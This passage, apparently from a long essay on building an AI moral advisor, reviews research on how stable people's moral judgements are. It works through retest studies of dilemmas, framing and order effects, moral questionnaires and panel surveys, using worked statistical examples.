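Suppose each person has a settled view of each case and, every time she answers, has a chance *e* of landing on the wrong side of it. She may be distracted, or misread a line. Her two answers disagree when one of them goes astray and the other doesn't, which can happen in either order:

chance of disagreement = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

Setting this equal to 0.14, and ignoring the midpoint of the scale, gives an *e* of about 0.076, or roughly 8%. The error rate is only a little over half the reversal rate because one stray answer is enough to make a pair disagree. The same calculation gives about 11% for Gas and 4% for Transplant.

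An 8% error rate matters a good deal for an advisor that derives its rules from sample cases. If it asked about 20 cases, it would record one or two stray answers on average, with only about a 21% chance of recording none.

The model assumes that people have a settled view to stray from. But the 14% is also consistent with people having no such view and constructing their values at the moment of choice, as Liu and colleagues believe they do. If people held a firm view in 72% of cases and had no view in the other 28%, choosing between the two answers at random, their answers would differ in half of that 28%, which is again 14% of all cases.

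If people make small errors in every case, the advisor should look harder for the user's view. If they are tossing coins in some cases and certain in the rest, it should recognise the cases where the user doesn't have a view. Asking each person three times cannot distinguish these two possibilities. For an error rate e, the chance that three answers are not all alike is 3e(1 − e), which is always 1.5 times the chance that two answers differ, so any mixture of error rates that produces the same disagreement between two answers also produces the same disagreement among three. Asking four times would help, because about 3% of cases would split two against two if errors were small everywhere, compared with more than 10% if people were tossing coins in some cases and certain in the rest.

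Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take seriously the possibility that people's real moral judgements are steadier than their study suggests. They paid participants a dollar a round to consider dilemmas involving sharks and paramilitaries, and people may not think about such cases as carefully as they would about a real decision. They also point out that how much error is tolerable depends on the use, since a centimetre matters much less when building a garden shed than when building a spaceship. Some psychologists use a single dilemma to classify a person as more or less utilitarian, and about one participant in seven would be classified differently the following week.

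An advisor would also mostly handle other kinds of questions, about honesty, fairness, friends and money. People might reverse their answers to these less often, because they have practice with them, or more often, because the considerations on each side are less stark. The dilemma study acknowledges that it cannot settle this.

### Whether people had reasons for changing

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third round after another 6–8 days to find out whether these were reasoned changes, and 241 people completed it and passed the checks. Answers had become slightly steadier. The average correlation between the second and third rounds was 0.74, 43% of ratings changed, and 12% reversed. The researchers used three tests for reasoned change.

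Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong first checked whether the changes lasted, since someone who changes her mind for a reason should usually keep the new answer. The odds of reversing on a dilemma again were 4.9 times as high for people who had reversed on it between the first two rounds as for people who hadn't. For changes of any size, the odds were 3.1 times as high. They conclude that the changes "did not generally persist".

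That claim is stronger than the odds support. A participant who moves from 1 to 2 and then to 3 has changed twice without returning to her first answer. Two reversals in a row do return a person to her original side, but the odds do not show that most people went back. If we treat the odds as a simple comparison of two groups and combine them with the overall reversal rates, about 32% of those who reversed once reversed again a week later, compared with about 9% of the rest, so most people who had changed sides did not change back within the week.

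A third of the people who changed sides went back to their first answer when asked again, which is fewer than if all the changes had been errors and more than if they had all been lasting. When someone gives two different answers and one is an error, it is equally likely to be the first or the second. If the second was the error, she will probably go back to her first answer, and if the first was, she will probably keep her new one. So if all the changes were errors, about half of these people should go back, as they also would if they were answering at random. If all the changes were lasting, hardly any would go back.

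In his master's thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) analysed the same 241 people slightly differently. His odds for a second reversal are higher, at 7.6, which would raise the share who went back to nearly 40%. He also tracked the direction of each change. For each point a rating rose between the first two rounds, it fell by an average of 0.39 points between the second and third, and the reverse held for ratings that had dropped. This is direct evidence of a partial return towards the first answer.

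The size of that return gives a rough idea of how much of the change was temporary. If ratings vary because of random error, which is fresh each time, and also because of changes that last, then:

average return = variance of error ÷ (2 × variance of error + variance of lasting change)

The return would be 0.5 if ratings changed only through error, and zero if they changed only through lasting shifts. A return of 0.39 means that temporary error accounts for 78% of the variance in week-to-week rating changes. On this simple model, reasoned change accounts for at most the other 22%, and probably less. Some of that 22% could be aimless drift. Some could also arise because people answered more erratically in the first round, before they knew the task, as the higher correlation between the later rounds suggests.

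The next test was whether reflective and open-minded people changed their answers more often, as they should if the changes came from reasoning. Participants completed a questionnaire on willingness to consider opposing evidence, another on enjoyment of hard thinking, and a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. None of these measures predicted whether ratings changed. Enjoyment of thinking weakly predicted more reversals and success at the puzzles weakly predicted fewer, a pattern that reasoned change would not produce. However, the short questionnaire on enjoyment of thinking had poor internal consistency, so that result is weak evidence.

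When the researchers asked participants directly, nearly half (46.5%) said they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas between rounds, but only 16% said this had changed their mind about any of them. Some of that 16% had not changed any ratings. The rest accounted for about 17% of all changes and 19% of reversals, hardly more than their share of the sample, so people who believed they had changed their mind were about as changeable as everyone else.

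The results therefore count against reasoning as the main cause of reversals, but they don't rule it out. Rehren notes that a person could be persuaded of one view in the second week and the opposite view in the third, with good reasons both times. A stronger experiment would give some participants arguments against their judgements between rounds and test whether their judgements changed more than those of the other participants.

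Growing confidence is not a good explanation either. If people had become surer of their views, ratings that changed but stayed on the same side should have become more extreme in the second round, but only 45% did.

### Why a total score can be steady while single verdicts flip

Other researchers have reported more reassuring results, often because they measured how many sacrifices a person approves of in total, not whether her answer to each dilemma stays the same. Suppose a participant approves of the sacrifice in Gas, Shark and Baby one week, and in Shark, Baby and Expedition the next. She has reversed on two dilemmas out of six, yet her total is three both times. A psychologist who wants to know how utilitarian she is would call her perfectly consistent, but the total would be little help to an advisor that has to tell her what to do in the Gas dilemma.

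The one earlier study that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer et al., 2017), tested 122 adults twice, at least eight days apart. Each time, participants said yes or no to the same five acts of sacrificing some people to save others. Their average answers across the five acts had a correlation of 0.66 between the two sessions, which Helzer and colleagues took as a sign of high consistency.

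Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say that their own 0.66 replicates this result. But theirs is the mean of six correlations, each for a single dilemma, and averaging a person's answers before correlating them normally gives a higher figure. Some made-up proportions show how much higher. Suppose that 30% of the variation in answers to one dilemma comes from people's general readiness to sacrifice one for many, 36% from their stable reactions to that particular case, and 34% from error. The retest correlation for that dilemma is the stable share, 0.66. In an average over six dilemmas, general readiness keeps its full weight, but case-specific reactions and error partly cancel out, and each shrinks to a sixth of its size. The correlation becomes:

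(0.30 + 0.06) ÷ (0.30 + 0.06 + 0.057) = 0.86

The same people giving the same answers can have a retest correlation of 0.66 or 0.86, depending on when the researcher takes the average. Single answers in the earlier study therefore probably had a retest correlation below 0.66, perhaps because yes-or-no questions record so little information, and the agreement between the two studies is partly a coincidence.

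Totals based on more judgements are even more stable. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 participants, Helzer and colleagues had each person make 32 judgements across eight contexts known to affect people's willingness to accept a sacrifice. People kept their position relative to one another, and their aggregated decisions were close to perfectly consistent. This is good evidence that people differ in their general willingness to accept a sacrifice, though they could still reverse many of their judgements on single cases.

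### Questionnaires about moral values

Researchers also usually use totals to measure moral values themselves. The best-known instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham, Nosek and colleagues presented in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011). It has 30 items, six for each of five sets of moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans' Endorsement*, respondents use half the items to say how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgements, such as whether someone acted unfairly. In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements such as "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal". A designer might use something close to this questionnaire to set a user's initial values.

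Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, later tested it against a questionnaire of their own, based on the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Rehren's thesis collects the retest correlations from both groups of researchers:

| Concern | Graham and colleagues: 123 students, about 37 days apart | Curry and colleagues: 137 adults, about a month apart |
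|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Loyalty | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Authority | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Purity | 0.82 | 0.75 |

By convention, psychologists often treat 0.70 as adequate. The questionnaire roughly meets that standard among the students but mostly falls short among the adults, though the time between sessions was similar. The students were about 20 on average and the adults 53, but it would be odd if people's values became less settled in middle age.

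The adults also answered the newer questionnaire twice over the same month, and their scores were much steadier. The seven correlations ranged from 0.66 for fairness to 0.87 for duties to family. On the older questionnaire, the correlation for fairness was only 0.46. Fairness does not mean quite the same thing in both questionnaires, but because the same people answered both over the same weeks, the difference reflects the questions as much as the people. A designer who wanted a stable record of a user's values would do well to start by choosing better questions.

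The number of questions also affects how stable people's values appear. Jonathan Haidt, who helped create the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, complains on his website The Righteous Mind about researchers who measured each foundation with two items. He argues that such a short measure will make the foundations look unstable whether or not they are, and that he and his colleagues would not endorse a version with fewer than 20 items in total. He has an interest in defending his own theory, but his statistical point is sound, for the same reason that the average of someone's answers to six dilemmas is steadier than their answer to one.

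Results for other moral scales are similar. *Moral expansiveness short form* reports a correlation of 0.61 among 307 people retested after five weeks on a measure of how widely they extend moral concern. *Moralized Rationality* reports retest correlations for a scale of how far people treat reliance on logic and evidence as a moral matter: 0.75 in a group retested after two months and 0.79 in a group retested after four. If people's views had been drifting steadily, the correlation should have been lower after the longer wait. It wasn't, which suggests that much of the shortfall from a perfect 1 comes from measurement error on the day of each test, which doesn't grow with the wait.

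Rehren found that people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as their answers to moral questionnaires. He had expected people to waver much more over the dilemmas, which are designed to be hard, than over ordinary moral claims. The average correlation for his dilemmas fell in the middle of the range for the questionnaires. He also compared reversals, using a separate panel of 127 people who had rated the questionnaire's moral statements on three occasions. Between 10% and 20% of their ratings reversed from one occasion to the next, depending on the moral foundation, compared with 12–14% for the dilemmas.

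The comparison is looser than it looks, because Rehren compared his own participants with other researchers' samples, and nobody answered both the dilemmas and the questionnaires. The panel answered again after one to two and a half years, while his participants answered again after a week. Some of the questionnaire correlations are for scores averaged over several items, while his are for single dilemmas. In *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing*, respondents rate the questionnaire's items from 0 to 5, which leaves no midpoint, so undecided people have to choose a side. Participants who were undecided about a dilemma could choose "neither". It is fair to conclude that dilemmas are not obviously worse than general statements, and that asking users about principles instead of cases would not by itself make their answers reliable.

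Some research on stability does not follow the same people over time. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* compares utilitarian leanings in separate samples from 2019 and 2023, so it can show only whether the average changed.

### Asking three times

If most reversals are error, an advisor could reduce them by asking about each case more than once and storing the majority answer. With three answers, the majority is wrong when at least two of them go astray:

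chance of a wrong majority = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

If *e* is 7.6%, taking the majority of three answers lowers the chance of a wrong entry to about 1.6%, and taking the majority of five lowers it to about 0.4%. In the example with 20 sample cases, asking three times would raise the chance of a record with no wrong entries from about 21% to about 72%, but it would take 60 questions. A designer could ask fewer by repeating only the contested cases, since one answer is already fairly reliable for a case like Transplant.

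The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they might not be. A user who is asked three times in one evening may be tired or angry for all three answers. She may also remember her earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent. If half of the 8% error came from conditions that affect all three answers alike, the majority answer would be wrong about 4.5% of the time, and much of the benefit would be lost. Spacing the questions over weeks would help with moods and memory, but not with framing effects.

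Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that passing circumstances may explain many of the reversals they found. For example, a participant might have been tired, drunk or sitting beside a smelly bin in one round. They did not test this, and they cite conflicting evidence for each influence.

Asking a user the same yes-or-no question three times always produces a majority, even if the user has no settled view and answers as if by coin toss. Three more answers a month later could easily favour the other side. An advisor should therefore keep the individual answers as well as the majority, because a two-to-one split suggests that the user's view may not be settled. Unanimous answers don't rule this out, since a user answering at random will give three matching answers a quarter of the time.

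Spacing the questions out also allows time for real changes of mind. Suppose the parent with the job offer says in January and March that she ought to decline it. She then has the long talk with her niece, and in October she says she ought to accept. Two of her three answers favor declining, so a system that treats every disagreement as error would discard the answer she had thought hardest about.

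## Experiments that change the wording, order or setting of a moral question

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated the same dilemmas from one week to the next but did not control anything else, so they could only guess why people's answers changed. In an experiment, researchers keep the facts of a case constant and deliberately change something around it, such as the wording, the preceding case or the smell of the room. The designer of an advisor also controls some of these things, since every questionnaire has to present its questions in some wording and order.

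### Gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman ran the best-known experiment on wording in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States expected a disease to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The outcomes were the same in both versions, but 72% of the first group chose the first programme, compared with 22% of the second group.

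McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants to estimate the usual size of such effects. When different groups saw the two wordings, their average answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average, or half the typical spread of answers within a group. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, this is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% approval.

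The true effect is probably smaller. Small experiments with weak effects were largely missing from the published record, and many results were at the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that journals or researchers had been selective. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 estimated results to stand in for the missing ones, the average effect fell to 0.22. An effect of that size is a gap of about nine percentage points on the same yes-or-no question.

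Both averages also depend heavily on the disease problem. Of the 243 effects in one of the comparisons, 207 came from that problem or an adaptation of it. Participants say which programme they favour, so their answers show a moral preference but not necessarily a judgement that the other programme would be wrong. The effect probably extends beyond epidemics, because it averaged 0.43 in scenarios with no lives at risk, close to the 0.51 in life-and-death scenarios. But only 25 effects came from scenarios with no lives at risk, so few of them could have involved the questions about honesty or friendship that a user might bring to an advisor.

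Other changes of wording matter less. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, online participants judged 15 short cases using one of four adjectives. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy", but the differences were small. *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996), an early study of both wording and order, also found effects that were inconsistent and not always large.

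### How many people would change their answer

Most of these experiments compare two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a gap between their answers shows that the wording caused a shift, but not how many individuals would have answered differently under the other wording.

Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of an act when the description mentions lives saved, and 40 of another 100 approve when it mentions lives lost. The simplest explanation is that 40% of people approve either way, 40% disapprove either way, and 20% follow the wording. But the same figures would appear if everybody changed. The 60% who approve under "saved" could all disapprove under "lost", while the other 40% did the opposite. The gap only sets limits:

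fewest who would change = difference between the two approval rates

most who could change = total of the two approval rates, or of the two disapproval rates, whichever is smaller

The upper limit holds because anyone who changes approves under exactly one wording and disapproves under exactly one.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, collected results from many experiments of this kind. Here are the limits for four of them, all of which varied the order of the cases:

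| Judgement | Agree in one order | Agree in the other | Fewest who would change | Most who could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a friend is worse than deceiving a stranger | 88% | 66% | 22% | 46% |
| Killing one person as a side effect of saving five is morally no different from killing one as a means | 70% | 54% | 16% | 76% |
| The bystander should not turn the trolley | 32% | 68% | 36% | 100% |
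| Pushing the man off the bridge is acceptable | 46% | 48% | 2% | 94% |

The upper limits are far-fetched, but people do sometimes move in opposite directions. One experiment in Demaree-Cotton's collection, by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, used a story in which a traveller can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. When the traveller was a man called Jim, 53% of non-philosophers said he was obliged to shoot, but only 19% said so when the traveller was "you". Among philosophers, the share rose from 9% for Jim to 36% for "you". If the researchers had tested an equal mix of the two groups and ignored their profession, they would have found 31% for Jim and 27.5% for "you". They might then have concluded that the wording hardly mattered, even though it must have affected the answers of at least 30% of the people in the mix.

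A more direct method is to give the same person both versions. If the second version follows soon after the first, people may recognise the case and repeat their answer, which hides the effect of the wording. After a longer gap, some people will change their answer for reasons unrelated to the wording, as 14% did within a week when only the characters' names had changed.

In the earlier example of 100 people, 20 follow the wording and 80 don't. If each answer also had a 7.6% chance of error, the rate that would explain that 14%, about 11 of the 80 would contradict themselves by accident. About 17 of the 20 would give different answers, and errors would hide the change in the other three. The study would therefore find 28 people with conflicting answers, and a control group that read the same wording twice would have 14. The true number, 20, lies between the 28 and the difference of 14, and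 a researcher can calculate it from the two groups' results.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested the same people for four kinds of framing effect. They argue that comparisons between groups cannot accurately estimate the extent of framing effects, and conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that tested both versions on the same people, although Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong believed that all earlier research had compared groups. The average effect in those articles was 0.67. This figure uses a different formula from the 0.50 for comparisons between groups, so the two do not show that framing has a stronger effect within people.

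### The order of the cases

The first row of the table comes from a story by Haidt and Baron in which a man, Nick, is selling a car from a year with a known defect. The buyer, Kathy, asks him which year had the defect, and he lies. Participants rated how immoral this was when Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who began with the stranger, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who began with the friend. An advisor that used such comparisons to learn how much friendship matters to its user would get a somewhat different answer depending on which version it showed first.

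The order of moral dilemmas also affects the judgments of professional philosophers, even though they know the standard cases and argue about consistency as part of their work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested them in two studies. In the first, published in 2012, philosophers and comparison groups judged pairs of dilemmas in one order or the other. One pair contrasted taking a life vest from somebody with not giving them one. Depending on the order, either 38% or 17% of those with a doctorate in ethics judged the act and the omission morally equal. Among people outside academia, the figures were 44% and 33%. On a similar pair about oxygen, the ethicists' answers shifted by only nine points, which was not statistically significant, but across the types of dilemma the philosophers shifted no less than the comparison groups.

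The order also affected which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. After one sequence of dilemmas, 62% of them agreed that killing one person as a means to saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect, compared with 46% after the other sequence. Among people outside academia, agreement moved seven points in the opposite direction. If an advisor asks for users' principles because their verdicts are unstable, those principles may also depend on the examples the users have just read.

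The second study used the trolley problem and a version of the disease problem, and did more to encourage reflection. Some participants had to wait before answering, and were told to consider other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. The effects were just as large. They were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew about such effects, who said they had held a stable opinion on the issue beforehand, or who claimed expertise on it. A short enforced pause is a weak test of what months of thought might do. But the result is evidence against relying on a prompt such as "please think carefully", or on a user's assurance that her view is settled.

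Horvath and Wiegmann got slightly more reassuring results when they later tested five well-known biases, as described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They worded one case, about a shark that eats swimmers, in terms of either people saved or people killed. Expert ethicists still showed some of the biases, though in some cases slightly less than laypeople did.

The order of the cases doesn't affect every verdict. In the experiment in the last row of the table, order made no significant difference to whether people accepted pushing the man off the bridge. But 94% accepted switching the trolley to the side track when they judged that case first, compared with 78% when they judged it after the push. People seem to shift their less firm verdict towards their firmer one.

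The largest order effects in Demaree-Cotton's collection, including the 36-point gap in the third row, come from *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012). But only 25 people saw the cases in each order, so the margin of error on that gap is about 26 points either way. The true effect could be anywhere from 10 to 62 points.

Part of an order effect may be reasonable. Someone who has just objected to pushing a man to his death may notice for the first time that switching the trolley also kills someone, and reconsider. By the end, though, both groups have read the same cases. If the comparison taught them something, those who judged the switch first should want to revise their answer, but these experiments recorded each answer when it was given, so they don't show whether people would.

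### One act alone or two side by side

Which of two acts people consider worse can depend on whether they judge the acts separately or together. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six studies with 719 participants in total. One act was killing a person directly and saving many others. The other was killing a person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, and saving only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two together. The reversal appeared both when different groups did the two tasks and when the same people did both, so at least some individuals must have contradicted themselves.

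Landy and colleagues found a similar flip when they changed how people answered. In a matching task, people supply the number that would make two options equal, such as how many lives a direct killing would have to save to be as acceptable as an indirect one. People favoured the direct killing, which saved many lives, more often in this task than when they simply chose between the options or rated them. People who trust their intuitions were more susceptible to some of these flips.

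Landy and colleagues count this as support for the view that people sometimes construct moral judgements on the spot, which is close to Liu and colleagues' view. But a stable concern can produce part of the pattern. It is hard to judge whether saving five people is a lot or a little without a comparison, but easy to see that saving 50 is more. A person who always cared about the number saved could therefore give it more weight when comparing options, because she could then tell what the number meant. This explains the change from separate to joint judgement better than it explains the gap between matching and choice, since people see both options in each of those tasks.

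Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, found something similar for environmental policy. Earlier research had asked people whether they would open a dam to save 20 species of fish upstream if doing so would kill two species downstream. Some refused, believing that killing fish is impermissible whatever the benefit. In Bartels's two studies, participants evaluated decisions like this, either to knowingly harm a resource and prevent greater harm to it, or to let the greater harm happen. When people saw one decision on its own, their approval of causing harm depended on whether they endorsed such moral rules and how much they relied on intuition. When they saw both decisions together, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether the harm was caused or allowed.

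In another study, Bartels varied 14 dilemmas in which six people would die unless someone harmed one person. A "vivid" version described the harmful act in more upsetting terms, and a "catastrophe" version raised the number at risk from six to 20. He concluded that people lean towards moral rules when a case draws attention to the violation, and towards costs and benefits when it draws attention to the consequences. However, the catastrophe version changes more than the description. It puts 14 more lives at risk, and few people would call it inconsistent to respond to that.

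An advisor that displays a ranked list of options puts its user in the joint condition, where total harm counts for more. If she entered her values one case at a time, the list might surprise her, and she would have some grounds for complaint whichever method the designer treated as correct.

Some evidence suggests that people prefer the answers they give after comparing similar cases. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and could then answer again. At first, 62% of the paired answers differed by at least a point. In the second round, people who again saw the cases on separate screens fully resolved 38% of these inconsistencies, while people who saw each pair on one screen fully resolved 52%. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they were consistent had no clear further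 benefit.

Chance explains some of the resolved pairs, since two answers that differ by accident will often match the next time. But chance should create as many inconsistencies as it removes, and the total inconsistency score fell in every group. It fell from 5.1 to 3.7 out of a possible 25 with separate screens, and from 5.1 to 3.0 with a shared screen. Some participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted consistency. Many were content to keep their answers even after acknowledging an inconsistency, so consistent answers may matter more to an advisor's designer than to its user.

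### Disgust, haste and a foreign language

For a while psychologists thought that passing feelings often changed people's moral judgements. If they did, a user's answers to an advisor's questionnaire could depend on where she filled it in. Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 published and unpublished results in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*. The results came from experiments in which researchers disgusted people before or during a moral task, for example with bad smells or tastes. Disgust made judgements more severe by 0.11 standard deviations on average, but the effect was about zero (−0.01) after correction for publication bias.

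Tastes and smells seemed to have the strongest effect in that analysis, but a later repeat of a well-known taste experiment did not reproduce its result. In the original, which had 57 participants, those who drank something bitter condemned other people's behaviour more harshly. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, repeated it in 11 samples with 1,137 participants and found effects near zero. Unpleasant tastes and smells are therefore unlikely to explain many of the reversals that people show from week to week.

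Evidence on whether haste changes moral judgments is mixed. Suter and Hertwig (*Time and moral judgment*, 2011) gave people either little or plenty of time to answer, and found that quick answers were more likely to follow moral rules in dilemmas where saving many meant seriously wronging an innocent person. But Tinghög and colleagues (*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 2016) found no significant effect of either time pressure or a distracting mental task when they gave four trolley-style dilemmas to more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. If haste matters, it probably matters only in certain cases.

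*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa and colleagues, 2014) reported that people are more willing to sacrifice one person for five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language, perhaps because a foreign language stirs less emotion. In two later preregistered experiments, Germans judged dilemmas in German or English and showed no such difference. Any effect must therefore be small or depend on details nobody has yet identified. The effects of disgust, haste and language are weaker evidence that moral judgements are unstable than the effects of describing outcomes as gains or losses.

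### Defending the opposite answer, and deciding for real

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that their recorded choice differs from the one they made. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions. After people had rated the statements, the researchers used a conjuring trick to replace two of them with their opposites, so the form misstated people's views. When asked to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

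They may still have had a view to begin with. A person who trusts the form in front of her may assume she misread the statement the first time, and may then easily think of something to say, because most moral questions have respectable arguments on both sides. The experiment also differs from a test of wording, since it shows people a false record of their own opinion. It does undermine an obvious safeguard, which is to display the stored values and ask the user "Is this what you think?" A confident yes would be weak evidence that the entry is right.

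The experiments described so far used imaginary cases or statements of opinion. Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave people a decision that seemed real. Five mice would receive an electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to a single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked, but participants did not know that. In this version, 16% refused to press the button, compared with 34% of those who only imagined the situation. Participants in the real version had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas beforehand, and their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button.

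The gap between 16% and 34% is an average difference between groups, subject to the limits described above. The failure of hypothetical answers to predict real behaviour is more troubling for tuning, because it concerns the same people on both occasions and the designer plans to generalise from sample cases to real ones. But each person made only one real decision, and 84% made the same one, which left little variation to predict. Shocking mice is also very different from killing people. Some participants may have pressed the button while thinking it wrong, in which case their hypothetical answers could have accurately reflected their judgement without predicting their behaviour.

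### Differences that ought to matter and differences that ought not

Intention and physical contact, which Liu and colleagues count among the effects of context, belong in a different category from order and disgust. When the order of the questions changes someone's answer, at least one of the two answers is a mistake by that person's own standards, because almost nobody would cite that order to defend a verdict. But almost everybody would defend treating a deliberate injury differently from an accident, so an advisor that ignored that difference would misrepresent its user.

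Physical contact is harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant, as the bridge trapdoor case showed, and so is the change from "Jim" to "you". Sinnott-Armstrong treats that change as irrelevant, but Demaree-Cotton points out that readers know a lot about their own motives, abilities and likely distress, and almost nothing about Jim's. If she is right, the big shifts in that experiment are partly responses to different facts.

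Some argue that even gain-and-loss wording can justify different answers. McDonald and colleagues included only pairs of versions with the same expected results, but they acknowledge the objection that a description can convey more than it states. For instance, a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, with the fate of the rest left open. McDonald and colleagues reply that this has to be shown case by case, and that different answers to versions that really are equivalent still reveal unreliability.

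People may be more consistent about which features of an act matter morally than about what to conclude from them. Dabbagh (2021) found that framing did not affect people's intuitions about whether a feature is morally relevant. Someone could be quite sure that having made a promise is a reason to keep it and that a friend's distress is a reason not to, while her verdict on whether to break it changes with the wording. That would help an advisor list a user's values, but not decide how much weight to give each one.

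### Demaree-Cotton's reply

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replies that the important question is how often framing changes a judgement. She takes the gap between two groups given different frames as the chance that a random person's judgement depends on the frame. If 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% under another, for example, the chance is 70%. She collected 30 statistically significant effects from published experiments, most of them on order. The gap averages about 20 points, so around 80% of judgements would be the same under either frame. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of a belief too unreliable to be justified had a 45% chance of error, and Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% reliability may well be good enough for a belief that one is still prepared to give up.

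McDonald and colleagues object that a gap between groups is not the chance that an individual would change their verdict. They are right, and the table above shows why. Demaree-Cotton's method assumes that nobody changes their verdict in the opposite direction to the overall shift. This assumption matters little in her own example, where between 70% and 90% of people would change. It matters a lot when the average gap is 20 points, because her 80% is then the highest possible share of people who would keep the same verdict.

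But McDonald and colleagues also say their analysis shows that moral judgements are less reliable than she suggests, and the size of their effect doesn't support that. An effect of 0.50 is a gap of about 20 percentage points on an evenly divided question, the same as her average. The corrected effect of 0.22 is a gap of nine points, which by her method would leave 91% of judgements unchanged. Her average is probably too high as well, because it leaves out experiments that found no significant effect and isn't corrected for publication bias. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) responds to a similar defence by the philosopher Joshua May, arguing that framing would be a problem even if it affected only a minority of judgements. This is the stronger objection for an advisor. If it asked about 20 evenly divided cases, a shift of nine to 20 points would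 mean that at least two to four answers depended on the wording, and if every question used the same style of wording, those answers would all shift in the same direction.

Demaree-Cotton considers the possibility that several frames act at once. If three independent influences each determined a fifth of judgements, only about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%) would be unaffected by all three. She replies that nobody has studied how such influences combine. Evidence that disgust and foreign language influence moral judgements has since held up poorly, which supports her by suggesting that fewer influences are at work than psychologists once believed. She also notes that a 20% chance of being swayed could mean that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are swayed every time, and she expects the truth to be in between.

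She also observes that the risk varies between answers. In the example with 60% and 40% approval, and assuming nobody moves against the frame, a third of those who approve under the "saved" wording do so because of it, while those who disapprove would disapprove under either wording. She sets this aside because people outside a laboratory seldom know which frame they are facing. But an advisor's designer knows how its questions were worded, and can treat an answer that goes against the wording as firmer than one that goes along with it.

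Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less in everyday life than in these experiments, because research outside ethics finds weaker effects where people hold strong attitudes or have a personal stake. That is plausible for someone wondering whether to cheat a friend, but less reassuring for someone who asks for advice because she is torn. A change of wording could also lower her confidence in her verdict without changing the verdict itself. An advisor that adds up weighted values must account for how strongly she holds a view as well as which side she is on. In the example of the bad manuscript, a small shift in the weight of honesty reversed the advice.

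## Surveys that follow the same people for months or years

Someone who sets up a moral advisor at 25 may still be using it at 40. The best evidence on how much her values will change over that time comes from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions at intervals. If one in seven verdicts on a dilemma changes within a week, two answers given ten years apart will often differ even when the person's view has stayed the same. Much of the debate about panel results is over how much of the difference is noise.

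### How error makes values look less stable

Panel researchers mostly report rank-order stability and mean-level change, and random error affects the two very differently. These made-up fairness scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, show four people's actual views and the answers they gave.

| | View in 2015 | View in 2025 | Answer in 2015 | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
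| Ben | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Cleo | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dev | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

All four people's actual views fall by one point, which is a large mean-level change, but their order stays the same and the correlation between the two years is 1. Each survey answer is wrong by one point, some too high and some too low. These errors cancel in the averages, so the survey still measures the fall correctly. But they reduce the correlation between the two years' answers to 0.45, which could mislead a reader who ignored the errors into thinking that the people's order had changed a lot.

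Researchers can correct for this if they know the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability in first survey × reliability in second survey)

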